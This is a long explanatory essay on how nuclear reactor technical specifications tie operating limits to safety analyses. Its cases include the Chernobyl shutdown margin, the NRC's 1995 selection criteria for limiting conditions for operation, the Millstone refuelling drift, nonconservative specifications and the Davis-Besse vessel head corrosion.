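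A low margin was dangerous for two reasons. The first is that having fewer rods in the core strengthens a feedback between steam and power. In this type of reactor, graphite slows the neutrons, and the cooling water's main effect is to absorb some of them. When water boils into steam, it absorbs fewer, so the chain reaction can speed up and boil still more water.

The other reason was the design of the rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, a column of water 1.25 metres tall sat beneath the graphite. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully. As it came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived.

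In calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was about 30. With a margin of 15, it reduced reactivity only weakly during the first six seconds, and with a margin of 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The emergency shutdown therefore needed a sufficient margin to work, so any analysis that relied on a shutdown also relied on the margin.

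The crew was preparing to test another assumption of the plant's safety case. The designers expected that if the plant lost all power, the still-spinning turbine would generate enough electricity to keep cooling pumps running for a short time. A 1982 test at Unit 3 had shown that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without this test.

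The margin was 31 rods when the crew began to reduce power early on 25 April. By 07:10 it had fallen to 13.2, low enough to require a shutdown, but the reactor kept running. The margin was 16.8 at 15:20 and 26 at 23:10. Shteynberg's commission assumed that the crew had knowingly broken the limit that morning. It also recorded that the computer program was leaving out 12 automatic control rods, and that an operator had noted this in the log. In the trade journal NEI Magazine, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued that those 12 rods were partly in the core and that the true margin was at least 15.

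After midnight, power fell unexpectedly to 30 megawatts of heat, when the test plan called for 700. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the crew had to withdraw more rods to bring the power back up. They got it to 200 megawatts and began the test anyway at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that investigators have not established. Alarms for a runaway rise in power came on within three seconds. Six seconds after that, another signal indicated that at least one of the tubes holding the fuel had burst.

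The margin just before the test was 8 rods, but nobody in the control room had that figure. Engineers calculated it afterwards at another plant, from data recorded on magnetic tape at 01:22:30. According to the IAEA, the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes to process readings from some 4,000 points. Otherwise, operators had to read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for an uneven scale, and add up the results by hand. No alarm sounded when the margin fell below 15 rods, and no automatic device shut the reactor down. The procedures did not cover what to do if the calculation was unreliable.

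Nobody had told the operators what the limit protected, either. They thought it ensured they had enough rods to keep the power evenly distributed across a very large core. According to Dyatlov, the limits of 26 and 15 had been introduced after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and staff at other plants understood them in the same way. The operating procedures encouraged this reading by leaving the margin off the list of important parameters to control and out of the section on planned shutdowns. One design document put the absolute minimum at 10.

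Some of the designers knew about the effect of the graphite, which engineers had measured in late 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief design engineer's organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it planned to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150, with the others at least half a metre into the core, but it never imposed the restriction. Shteynberg's commission also calculated that the proposal would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, when the existing minimum was 15. The Chernobyl operators did not know the real causes of the Leningrad accident either. The reactor there had been running well below 15 rods beforehand, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect.

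It is tempting to conclude that the crew would have respected the limit if someone had explained it. That seems likely to me to overstate what the record can support, since

 the same crew also changed the test plan on the spot when it could not reach the intended power. The IAEA still considers the operators' actions ill judged. But a crew that believes a limit is about evenly distributed power may reasonably think that it can wait until the test is over. A crew that knows its emergency shutdown may fail below 15 rods has a much stronger reason to stop. The Bases of a US specification supply that kind of reason.

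An explanation would not have been enough, because the operators could not see the margin in time to act on it. In American terms, the Soviet designers treated the margin as an LCO, with a threshold and a required action for the crew. That works for the boron concentration in a tank, because it changes slowly and staff can sample it. But a limit needs an automatic device to enforce it when a violation can leave the reactor without a working shutdown system and the resulting power surge takes seconds.

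The number itself was also a poor measure of safety. A total of 15 rods' worth doesn't show where the rods are, and the IAEA notes that rods near the edge of the core cannot reduce the reaction quickly. Shteynberg's commission described how the same conditions could arise without any violation. A reactor at full power with a permitted margin of 26 could undergo an automatic power reduction. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the margin below 15, and the shutdown that the procedures then required could itself have set off the accident.

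The cause of the surge on 26 April remains uncertain. The IAEA considers the insertion of the rods probably decisive, together with extra steam as coolant flow fell. One Soviet design institute calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel. The repairs dealt with both possibilities. Soviet engineers removed the water columns beneath the graphite, added fixed absorbers to the core and installed a shutdown system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. They raised the minimum margin from 15 to 30 and had the computer recalculate it every five minutes. They also planned a display on the control board and a signal that would shut the reactor down if the margin fell too low. Representatives of the institute responsible for the reactor's science later concluded that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

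## 1982 to 1995: deciding which assumptions must be binding

At Chernobyl, the procedures omitted a vital limit from the list of parameters for the operators to control. American plants had almost the opposite problem. The AEC's 1968 rule had no test for what to leave out of their technical specifications, which contained so many limits that it was hard to pick out the ones the safety analysis depended on.

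In the Federal Register, the NRC described a trend since 1969 toward including in technical specifications "essentially all other Commission requirements governing the operation of nuclear power reactors". Every change to a specification needs a licence amendment, so applications for amendments had increased several-fold, diverting NRC and plant staff from more important requirements. If a crew can't meet an unnecessary LCO in time, they may also have to shut down the reactor over something that no accident calculation uses.

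### The Trojan fuel pool

An early attempt to decide which assumptions must be binding came out of a dispute about spent fuel. Portland General Electric wanted to store more of it in the cooling pool at its Trojan plant in Oregon. The State of Oregon did not oppose the change but wanted conditions attached. A licensing board saw no advantage in writing the pool's water chemistry into the technical specifications, and the state appealed. State officials worried less about the utility's plans than about being unable to hold it to them if it changed its mind.

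In 1979 the NRC's appeal board held that specifications should cover only conditions needed to prevent an abnormal event that could cause "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". Impure water, for example, usually corrodes metal slowly enough for staff to notice and correct the problem, so on the board's reading a requirement to keep the water pure could be sensible, even important, without belonging in the licence. According to the NRC's *Affirmative Session 79-30 re SECY-A-79-54, review of ALAB-531*, the Commission (the appointed members who head the agency) then decided to review the general question of what the specifications should include.

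The board's formula was hard to apply. A closed accumulator valve threatens nobody until a pipe breaks, so whether the threat counts as immediate depends on how far ahead one looks. The Commission later called the formula a "subjective statement" of purpose.

### The two-tier proposal

On 30 March 1982 the NRC proposed splitting the specifications into two groups. The first would stay in the licence, and the licensee would still need approval to change it. The second, called supplemental specifications, would be outside the licence. The licensee could change most of these without prior approval, within set conditions, and the NRC would review the changes afterwards.

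The insurers ANI/MAELU wrote to the NRC about the proposal that October. They liked the idea of two groups but doubted that the wording would keep either group small. They objected to phrases such as "relating to" and "important to safety". The second group was to include "important support systems", which they thought could mean almost any system in the plant.

Their example was the steam dump, which releases surplus steam without sending it through the turbine. It can make some accidents milder, and it reduces the demands on the safety valves. But the analysts do not rely on it, and they allow for it failing in an unhelpful way. The conclusions of the safety analysis therefore hold even if the steam dump is broken, and the insurers saw no reason to include it in the technical specifications.

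They suggested that the rule state the purpose of technical specifications, "to validate the technical assumptions relied on in the safety analysis", and that the Bases name the accident that made each requirement necessary. A reviewer could then look for requirements not tied to any accident, and for accident assumptions not protected by any requirement. The NRC deferred the proposal because it had trouble defining criteria for the split and had more urgent licensing work.

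### Four criteria

In autumn 1985 an NRC task group and a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, each proposed criteria for choosing LCOs. The NRC adopted three, with slight changes, in an interim policy statement on 6 February 1987. It also listed four systems that plants should keep in their specifications because operating experience and risk studies had shown they were important. The NRC made that reasoning a fourth criterion in its final policy statement of 22 July 1993.

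According to *Proposed Rulemaking Package for 10 CFR 50.36, "Technical Specifications"* (Taylor, 1994), a paper the NRC's executive director sent to the commissioners, the agency's staff would have used the policy statement to apply section 50.36 as it stood. But the Commission wanted the criteria in the rule itself, and they took effect on 18 August 1995. An item needs an LCO if it meets any one of the criteria.

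| Criterion | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed instruments that detect a significant abnormal degradation of the reactor coolant boundary and indicate it in the control room | Leak detection system |
| 2 | A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that is an initial condition of an analysis in which a barrier fails or is challenged | Boron concentration in the accumulators |
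| 3 | Equipment on the primary success path that acts to limit such an accident or disturbance | Emergency diesel generators |
| 4 | Other equipment that matters significantly for public safety, judging by experience at working plants or by a probabilistic risk assessment | Standby liquid control system |

The wording was still open to interpretation. In 1988 NRC staff reviewed how the owners of each manufacturer's plants had applied the interim criteria, and settled several disputed points.

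They read Criterion 1 as covering instruments that detect actual leaks, but not those that detect early signs of a leak or help to locate one. That excludes earthquake sensors, monitors for loose metal parts and valve position indicators. The last exclusion is a little surprising after Three Mile Island, where the crew misread the state of a relief valve. But an instrument that operators need for an essential manual action after an accident can still qualify under Criterion 3.

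The "primary success path" in Criterion 3 is the equipment that the safety analysis relies on to keep the consequences of an accident within limits. It includes the support systems and the second train, which the plant needs in case of a single failure. It excludes backups that the analysis does not rely on. For example, some reactors have a device that keeps control rods from being withdrawn during startup. The device only backs up an automatic trip, so only the trip needs an LCO. The insurers' steam dump falls outside the criterion for the same reason.

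The staff also had to decide which limits the success path must meet. NRC reviewers sometimes accept only a small fraction of the radiation dose that the regulations allow, to compensate for uncertainty in the calculations. The staff chose the reviewers' stricter limit, so a filter needed to meet it is part of the success path, even if the plant could meet the regulations without that filter.

Criterion 4 covers equipment that the accident analyses leave out. For example, the standby liquid control system pumps a neutron-absorbing solution into a boiling water reactor if the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. A design basis analysis normally assumes that the rods work, so it doesn't rely on this system, but the system would matter a great deal if they failed. The 1988 reviewers also insisted on keeping the instruments for shutting down the reactor from outside the control room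 in the technical specifications. No accident analysis required them, but a fire could drive the operators out, and fires can contribute significantly to the risk of a core melt.

### Initial conditions and the moderator temperature coefficient

Criterion 2 connects the licence to the safety analysis most directly, because it turns the starting values of the accident calculations into limits. The NRC explains in its final policy statement (copy in Grimes, 1994) that it presumes the risk to the public is acceptably low while the plant stays within those values.

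The NRC reviewers decided that the criterion covered restrictions and equipment that prevent accidents nobody has analysed, rejecting a narrower reading that confined it to process variables such as pressure and temperature. For instance, interlocks keep shut some valves that separate the high-pressure reactor cooling system from pipes built for much lower pressure. If those valves opened with the reactor at full pressure, the weaker pipes could burst. The plant depends on the interlocks because its accident calculations do not cover that event. Curves that limit the pressure at each temperature also qualify, since cold steel is more brittle than warm steel.

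Another reading would have limited the criterion to values that operators can monitor and control directly from the control room. It would have excluded the moderator temperature coefficient, which strongly affects how a reactor behaves in an accident.

In a pressurised water reactor, the cooling water is also the moderator: it slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer of them, which weakens the chain reaction. The coefficient measures the size of this effect:

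α = change in reactivity ÷ change in water temperature

A negative coefficient is useful when the reactor overheats, because the rising temperature pushes the power back down. It works against the operators when the water suddenly cools, as it does when a steam pipe breaks and draws too much heat from the reactor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficient is −0.03% Δk/k per °F and the water cools by 100°F. The change in reactivity is

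(−0.03) × (−100) = +3% Δk/k

If the control rods leave the core 3.5% Δk/k below the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, the core stays shut down with 0.5% to spare. With a coefficient of −0.04, the same cooling adds 4%, and the reaction could restart with the rods still in. A real calculation would let the coefficient vary with temperature and include the boron that the emergency pumps add, but the direction of the effect is the same.

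The coefficient also changes as the fuel burns. When the water expands, some of the neutron-absorbing boron dissolved in it leaves the core too, which partly cancels the weakening of the reaction. This effect is strongest with fresh fuel, when the water contains the most boron, so the coefficient is usually least negative early in the fuel cycle and most negative near the end. Analysts have to use the least negative value for accidents that heat the water and the most negative value for accidents that cool it. A specification that protects both calculations needs an upper and a lower limit.

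The control room has no gauge for any of this. Core engineers determine the coefficient from periodic measurements and calculations, then tell the operators if they need to restrict how they run the reactor. The staff decided that this was enough to bring the coefficient under Criterion 2. They treated hot channel factors, which compare the hottest parts of the core with the average, the same way. Technicians or engineers check these factors periodically.

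The Chernobyl crew also depended on a calculated quantity, but theirs could change faster than the computer could calculate it. Periodic checks suit the moderator temperature coefficient much better because it changes predictably over months. Criterion 2 does not itself require the measurement to be fast enough for the hazard. Whether it is fast enough depends on the surveillance interval and on whether an automatic device also protects the plant.

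The staff excluded pure design requirements. They counted a design feature as an initial condition only if operators, or people working under their direction, control it. A crew can reopen a valve within 24 hours, but it can't thicken the wall of a reactor vessel, so a completion time for the wall would be meaningless. The design features category and the rules on plant modifications cover pure design requirements instead.

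The safety analysis also assumes that its heat transfer formulas are accurate, that the builders followed the design, and that operators will take certain steps after the accident begins. None of these assumptions is an initial condition in the sense of Criterion 2, so a plant could have an LCO for every item that meets the criterion and still have a false assumption elsewhere in its analysis.

The reviewers also widened the criterion to cover design basis events anywhere in the safety analysis report, not just in the two chapters that contain most of the accident calculations. A plant near a serious chlorine hazard might therefore need an LCO for its chlorine detectors, even though most plants could remove that LCO.

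### What moved out of the licence

The 1988 review went through the standard specifications one LCO at a time.

| Manufacturer | LCOs reviewed | LCOs kept | Share that could move out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 165 | 92 | 44% |
| Babcock and Wilcox | 137 | 75 | 45% |
| Combustion Engineering | 159 | 87 | 45% |
| General Electric, BWR/4 | 124 | 81 | 35% |
| General Electric, BWR/6 | 144 | 86 | 40% |

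For Westinghouse, that meant 73 LCOs could leave the licence. Seventeen dealt with radioactive releases and environmental monitoring, and eight with fire protection. Reactor coolant chemistry would no longer need a specification, although Oregon had wanted one even for the water around Trojan's stored fuel. The list also included meteorological instruments and the crane over the spent fuel pool.

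These counts overstate how much the NRC gave up, because in some cases only the separate LCO disappeared. For example, control rod drop time no longer needed its own LCO, but if the drop-time test was necessary to show that the rods were operable, it had to move to the LCO for the rods. In its review, the staff concentrated on the items that the owners wanted to remove and generally did not check the owners' reasons for keeping the rest.

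The decisions on fire protection are harder to explain. The staff kept the remote shutdown instruments, which help operators cope with a fire, because fire was a significant risk, yet they let sprinklers, hose stations and fire barriers move out of the specifications. The owners had checked that nothing on their lists was of prime importance in limiting the accidents that dominate risk, and the staff largely agreed with their results. It is still odd for the licence to cover those instruments but not the equipment that would contain or put out the fire.

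Many of the relocated requirements went into the safety analysis report, where the licensee could change them without asking the NRC unless the change failed the test in section 50.59. Others went into the quality assurance plan, the security plan or the fire protection plan, each with its own rules for changes. If a requirement fitted none of these documents, the NRC decided case by case whether it needed another enforceable control. In each application, the licensee had to state the requirement's new location and method of control.

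In September 1992 the NRC published the improved standard specifications, with clearer wording and fuller Bases, in five volumes covering the designs in the table. In its 1993 policy, the NRC asked that the Bases state which criterion makes a specification necessary, why the limit has its value, and what justifies running the plant while the LCO is not met. This was close to what the insurers had asked for in 1982. The NRC staff did not issue Trojan specifications based on the new Westinghouse standard until 31 March 1995, when the plant had closed permanently and had no fuel in its reactor (NRC 1996).

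Existing plants did not have to adopt any of this. The NRC had at first believed that only the whole package of improvements would make plants safer, but by 1993 it was willing to let licensees adopt parts of it. So a licensee could apply to remove requirements it found burdensome and leave the rest of its specifications alone, as long as it adopted all the requirements related to each part it chose. To add a requirement from the new standard that the licensee had not accepted, the NRC generally had to satisfy the backfit rule, which restricts new demands on licensed plants. It could still refuse a request that would leave the plant without adequate protection.

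### Objections and replies

Most of the 29 commenters on the interim policy supported it. Three did not, mainly because they thought requirements would be harder to enforce outside the specifications. A commenter on the later rule raised the same concern. The Commission replied in the Federal Register that the change would not weaken its ability to act on significant safety issues. The Commission would still require compliance with technical specifications, and it "expects adherence to commitments contained in licensee-controlled documents".

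This reply is only partly convincing. In its 1993 policy, the Commission had acknowledged that the other documents lacked the "direct enforceability" of specifications. It could still penalise a licensee that changed its safety analysis report without following section 50.59, but a licensee that followed the procedure correctly could relax the limit on its own without committing a violation. For hose stations or weather instruments, that loss of control may be a reasonable trade for a shorter licence. The Commission would have made a stronger case by defending that trade than by denying that enforcement would suffer.

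The objection about public participation was stronger. Under the Atomic Energy Act, if an interested party requests a hearing on a licence amendment, the NRC must hold it before the amendment takes effect, unless the NRC finds that the change involves no significant hazards. The Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes a case about larger fuel storage pools at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, in which a court ruled that the NRC had broken its own rules for making that finding. Opponents could therefore enforce the hearing right against the regulator as well as the licensee.

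Marvin Lewis, a Philadelphia resident, wrote to the NRC that he worried licensees would be able to change relocated limits without giving anyone the chance to intervene. Grimes answered that section 50.59 would identify the changes that needed review, and that the NRC welcomed comments "as public notices are issued". But many later changes would involve no amendment, and so no such notice. The Commission's formal reply in 1995 was that the public could take part when a licensee applied to move a requirement out. That is true, but the public has no opportunity to object to most of the changes the licensee makes afterwards. The Commission also said that it wanted fewer amendment requests, which would mean fewer occasions for a hearing.

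The same commenter challenged the NRC's claim that oversized specifications had caused an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". The commenter argued that an agency that calculated the risks of nuclear power ought to be able to measure this impact too, and added, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The Commission agreed that its methods had limits but said these should not stop it from making worthwhile improvements.

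That answer is weak because the supposed harm was a main reason for the rule. The harm is plausible, since people who must track 165 LCOs have less time for each one. Lost attention is hard to measure, but the NRC could have counted some other effects. Licensees already had to report every completed shutdown that their specifications required. The agency could have counted how many of those came from LCOs that failed all four criteria, to get at least a rough idea of the unnecessary disturbance. The rule's published justification contains no such count.

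Criterion 4 drew criticism from the industry and from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which wanted the staff to explain what "significant to public health and safety" meant. An industry commenter thought the criterion went beyond the adequate protection that the law requires. The Commission answered that an item qualifies if it is needed for adequate protection or would provide "substantial additional protection". The criterion can therefore go beyond the legal minimum, but the Commission's answer set no threshold for how much risk makes an item qualify.

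Risk calculations could justify adding an item to the specifications, but under the Commission's 1993 policy they could not by themselves justify removing one that met Criteria 1 to 3. This limit protected the assumptions of the safety analysis from a risk model that might be wrong or incomplete. It was still unclear what else a licensee might have to include. The advisory committee had wanted the missing definition in a regulatory guide, but Taylor told the commissioners in 1994 that the staff planned no such guide and would give more detail when it published the final rule. In that rule, the Commission named the four systems it had already identified and left the rest to risk guidelines that its staff had yet to write.

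## 1996 to 2020: when obeying the limits did not protect the analysis

The 1995 criteria determine which assumptions of a plant's safety analysis need a binding limit. A plant can obey all those limits and still differ from the plant the analysts described. Its staff may run it in ways the safety analysis report does not cover, a limit may have the wrong value, or the tests may be too weak to reveal that an assumption has failed. American plants had all three problems over the next 25 years.

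### Refuelling at Millstone

Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, shut down about every 18 months to replace part of its fuel. Used fuel keeps producing heat, so staff move it into a pool with its own cooling system. In an ordinary refuelling they were meant to move about a third of the core, but they routinely moved all of it. They were also meant to wait 250 hours after shutdown before moving a full core, but sometimes began after about 65. George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, realised that this much heat might make the pool boil. His complaint became national news in March 1996.

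A standard approximation gives an idea of the heat involved. If a reactor has run at full power P₀ for T seconds, then t seconds after shutdown its fuel still produces

P ≈ 0.062 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

After an 18-month run, decay heat is about 0.34% of full power 65 hours after shutdown and 0.22% after 250 hours. For a reactor that produces 2,000 megawatts of heat, roughly the size of Millstone 1, the pool would have to remove about 6.8 megawatts instead of 4.4. Moving the whole core instead of a third also roughly triples the heat from newly unloaded fuel. The pool might still have coped, but the company was relying on an analysis that assumed a different refuelling from the one it carried out.

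The NRC put the Millstone units on its "Watch List" of problem plants in January 1996 and sent in a special team that spring. At Unit 3, the team found operating, testing and maintenance practices that did not match the safety analysis report, so the problems extended beyond one fuel pool. The company shut all three reactors, and Unit 1 never ran again. In December 1997 the NRC (1997) proposed fines totalling $2.1 million, its largest civil penalty up to then. The company had modified equipment without updating the report, and the NRC concluded that safety margins had shrunk, at times for long periods, and that the plant had sometimes violated its technical specifications. According to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*, the agency also criticised an arrogant management style and discrimination against employees who reported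 safety lapses.

The NRC did not fine the company separately for the refuelling practice. Its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) cited four violations connected with fuel moves before 1993. The NRC also found that the company had twice given it incomplete and inaccurate information about them. The violations were more than five years old, too old for a civil penalty. The NRC said it would have waived a fine anyway, partly because the 1997 penalty covered the same underlying problems and the plants had been shut down to fix them.

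One plant had drifted this far from its report, so others might have too. In March, the NRC's *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996) warned every reactor licensee about the problem. Taylor's *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* described a wider programme in which inspectors compared other plants with their reports. In October, the NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) required licensees to supply information that would give the agency more confidence that they were operating and maintaining their plants within their design bases. A design basis is the set of functions that equipment must perform and the values to which engineers designed it.

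A written assurance is unreliable if the company does not know its own plant, so the NRC also began special design inspections at selected plants, starting with St. Lucie, Three Mile Island and Washington Nuclear Project-2 (NRC, 1997). The inspection teams included design specialists from engineering firms, who could compare a plant with its original design as well as with its current paperwork.

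### What a licensee may change by itself

A plant can differ from its original safety analysis report and still be safe. Licensees replace pumps, rewrite procedures and correct calculations all the time, and the NRC could not review every change. Section 50.59, which dates from 1962, determines which changes it must review. At a briefing in May 1996, the NRC heard that the reviews following Millstone also covered the use of this rule. The agency rewrote the rule in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999).

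A licensee first checks whether a proposed change affects the job that equipment is designed to do, how it does that job, or an evaluation showing that it can. This applies even to parts that the report doesn't mention. If the report describes a pump but not its bearings, new bearings still need an evaluation if they could affect the pump's performance. If the change would alter a technical specification, the licensee must apply for an amendment. Otherwise, the licensee compares the change with a list of criteria and needs the NRC's approval if the change meets any of them.

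| Subject of the test | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents already analysed | Their probability or consequences may increase | Their frequency or consequences increase more than minimally |
| Equipment malfunctions already analysed | Their probability or consequences may increase | Their likelihood or consequences increase more than minimally |
| New accidents | An accident of a different type becomes possible | Unchanged |
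| New malfunctions | A malfunction of a different type becomes possible | A malfunction with a different result becomes possible |
| Safety margin | The margin defined in the basis for a specification shrinks | The plant exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier, or the licensee departs from an analysis method described in the report |

The old wording was strict, because almost any change "may" slightly raise the probability of something. The Commission concluded that a literal reading placed a heavy burden on licensees with no clear safety benefit. The old rule also called a change that needed review an "unreviewed safety question", which led people to confuse the need for review with a finding that the change was unsafe, so the Commission dropped the term.

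"Minimal" needed a definition, at least for radiation doses. Most commenters wanted to let a licensee raise the calculated dose by up to 10% of the gap between the current value and the regulatory limit, and this became the working rule. Suppose that the limit is 25 rem and the analysis gives 15. The gap is 10, so a change may add 1 rem without approval. The next change starts from 16 and may add 0.9. After n changes of the maximum size, the remaining gap is

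10 × 0.9ⁿ rem

Seven such changes would use up just over half of the original gap, although each was minimal when the licensee made it. The dose can never reach the limit this way, and a separate cap at the NRC's stricter review guidelines can stop the process earlier. Still, small losses can accumulate because the rule has licensees compare each change with the current plant rather than the plant the NRC first licensed.

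The Commission's revised rule treats a change in calculation method as a change to the plant. Otherwise, a licensee could adopt a more favourable method, update its report, and later argue that a change to the plant needed no approval because the new calculation still gave an acceptable result. The Commission had also worried that licensees might bundle several modifications so that one concealed the harm done by another. It accepted that closely connected changes could sometimes share an evaluation, but left the details to guidance.

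The practice at Millstone raised a harder problem because nobody had proposed it as a change. The NRC calls such a discrepancy between a plant and its report a "de facto" change, and has sometimes penalised licensees under section 50.59 for failing to evaluate one. One commenter asked the agency to limit the rule to changes that a licensee proposes. The Commission refused, reasoning that in such a case the licensee is proposing to change the report to match the plant, and must get any approval this requires before closing the matter.

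That gives a licensee a lawful way to deal with drift after finding it. But the section 50.59 process cannot reveal drift, because it starts when someone recognises that they are changing something, and a crew that has always refuelled the same way has no reason to fill in the form.

### When the number in the licence is wrong

A crew can also follow both the specifications and the report exactly and still rely on a limit that does not protect the analysis. The industry calls such a limit a nonconservative technical specification. The NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (1998) describes two cases in which the licensee discovered the problem and then did not correct the licence.

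In one case, engineers reviewed the system that supplies cooling water to a plant's emergency equipment. The plant's specifications set a minimum level for the water source, and the engineers found that this level might be too low to give all the equipment enough flow in every accident. The company told its operators to keep the level higher and drafted an application to correct the licence. It then put the application aside to prepare for an outage, reasoning that the plant was safe in the meantime. It never reported the problem, and the NRC found out after about a year.

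The other case involved the minimum critical power ratio. In a boiling water reactor, this compares the power at which part of the fuel would lose effective cooling with the power it is producing, much like the 1.17 heat-flow ratio in a pressurised water reactor. The limit has to be strict enough that the fuel survives if an operator withdraws a control rod by mistake. A monitor helps by blocking the rod if it moves too far. The licensee had changed how it operated the monitor and later changed its fuel design. After these changes, the old limit might not have prevented damage. The licensee imposed stricter limits internally and added a clarification to its specifications, but did nothing more until the NRC asked why it was still relying on these measures.

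Even a safety limit, the most serious kind of specification, can turn out to be too lax. At Nine Mile Point in New York State, NRC inspectors recorded a warning to the licensee from General Electric, whose earlier, generic calculations might have set the safety limit on this same ratio too low for the fuel actually in the two reactors. Both units adopted temporary limits until General Electric finished an analysis for that fuel cycle.

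According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, most nonconservative specifications come from an unnoticed inconsistency with the safety analysis, sometimes dating from when the plant was licensed. Others appear when engineers correct an error in the analysis. The required action can also be wrong. For instance, a specification might require the crew to reduce power to a level meant to prevent an accident from overpressurising the reactor, and a new calculation might show that the level is too high. A limit looser than the industry standard is not necessarily nonconservative, because the plant's own analysis may support it. A missing specification does not count as a nonconservative one.

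### From discovery to amendment

An invented example, based on the institute's diesel fuel case, shows what a licensee should do. Engineers calculated that an emergency generator burns 190 gallons an hour, so a seven-day supply is 190 × 168, or 31,920 gallons, and the specification requires 32,000. They then discover that the generator burns 200 gallons an hour at its accident load. A seven-day supply is therefore 33,600 gallons, and a tank at the licensed minimum would run dry after 160 hours, eight hours short of seven days.

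The licensee must immediately check whether the plant is safe. If the tank holds 34,000 gallons, the generator can still perform its function. If it holds 32,500, engineers have to evaluate whether the generator is operable. If they decide it is not, the crew must follow the required action for an inoperable generator, even though the fuel level is above the nonconservative limit in the licence.

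The company then instructs its operators to keep at least 33,600 gallons in the tank. It can impose this administrative control at once because the control is stricter than the specification, so operators who follow it obey both. If the reactor is shut down and the specification does not apply, the control must be in place before the plant returns to a condition where the specification applies. Some companies insert a coloured page in their copy of the specifications so that nobody mistakes the old number for a safe one.

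A licensee can't do the reverse. If engineers find that 32,000 gallons is more than the generator needs, the crew must keep 32,000 gallons in the tank until the NRC approves a lower figure. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessarily strict limit wastes some fuel and effort, but relaxing a limit by mistake could leave the plant without protection.

A licensee that finds a nonconservative specification must review how the plant actually ran and compare that with the reporting triggers of 1983, because the specification is not reportable in itself. If the tank always held 34,000 gallons, there may be nothing to report. If a low level had left the generator inoperable for longer than its completion time, the licensee would have to file a report even though its crew had obeyed the specified limit.

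This limits event reports to actual events. But a licensee can find a dangerous error in its licence and file no event report because the plant never ran near the faulty limit. Other plants that use the same fuel or calculation may have the same error, and their operators would have no event report to learn from. The institute advises licensees to tell their NRC project manager about such errors promptly, and the agency's resident inspectors monitor the system in which each plant records its problems and repairs. But the cooling-water case shows how long a company could keep quiet when it ignored the rules and advice available at the time.

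Finally, the licensee must correct the mismatch, normally by applying to amend the specification. It may instead be able to revise the safety analysis, if a better calculation shows that the existing limit is adequate and section 50.59 allows the revision. Administrative controls, such as a company instruction to follow a stricter limit, are acceptable only as a temporary measure, even if everyone at the plant follows them. The company can withdraw its instruction, and the licence would still permit the unsafe value.

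On 7 December 2020 the NRC endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute guidance as an acceptable way to handle these cases and withdrew its 1998 letter. Plants can choose whether to follow the guidance, but they must comply with the underlying reporting and corrective-action rules.

### Davis-Besse: a leak within the limit

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel on top of the reactor vessel, next to a nozzle they were repairing, one of the tubes through which the control rod drives enter. Water had leaked from the reactor through a crack in the nozzle and boiled away, and the boric acid it left behind had corroded a hole more than six inches deep. At that spot, only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's pressure. Designers had included the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to carry the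 load.

The plant's specifications allowed leaks of up to 10 gallons a minute from identified sources, such as a valve seal that drains into a tank, and 1 gallon a minute from unidentified ones. They allowed no leakage through the metal of the reactor coolant boundary, so any leak through a nozzle crack was a violation.

The trouble was that the crew could not measure that last kind of leak separately. Operators estimate leakage with a water balance:

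leak rate = (water at the start + water added − water at the end) ÷ elapsed time

They then subtract the leaks they can account for. In the last years before the discovery, the unidentified remainder at Davis-Besse was mostly around 0.1 to 0.2 gallons a minute. That was higher than the plant's usual rate but no more than a fifth of the limit, and they could not tell from the figure whether the water came from a harmless valve or a cracked nozzle.

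A leak far below the limit of 1 gallon a minute can still leave a lot of boric acid. If a crack leaked 0.05 gallons a minute and the water contained 1,000 parts per million of boron, it would release about 26,000 gallons, or 219,000 pounds, of water in a year. Boric acid weighs about 5.7 times as much as the boron in it, so this water would carry about 1,250 pounds of acid. The limit makes sense as a warning that a pipe may be about to break, but it was a poor way to detect slow corrosion, which depends on where the water goes and how long the leak lasts.

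As a further protection, staff were supposed to inspect the vessel head during refuelling and clean off boric acid, but a structure above the head made access difficult, and they left deposits in place in more than one outage. By 2000 some of the deposits were rust-coloured. Boric acid also clogged the air coolers in the containment building, and technicians had to change the filters on the building's radiation monitors every couple of days instead of about once a month. Staff dealt with each nuisance separately.

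The NRC also missed a chance to catch the problem earlier. In August 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, it asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, persuaded the agency to let the reactor operate until 16 February 2002. The plant then stayed shut for two years, and in 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, more than twice the Millstone penalty.

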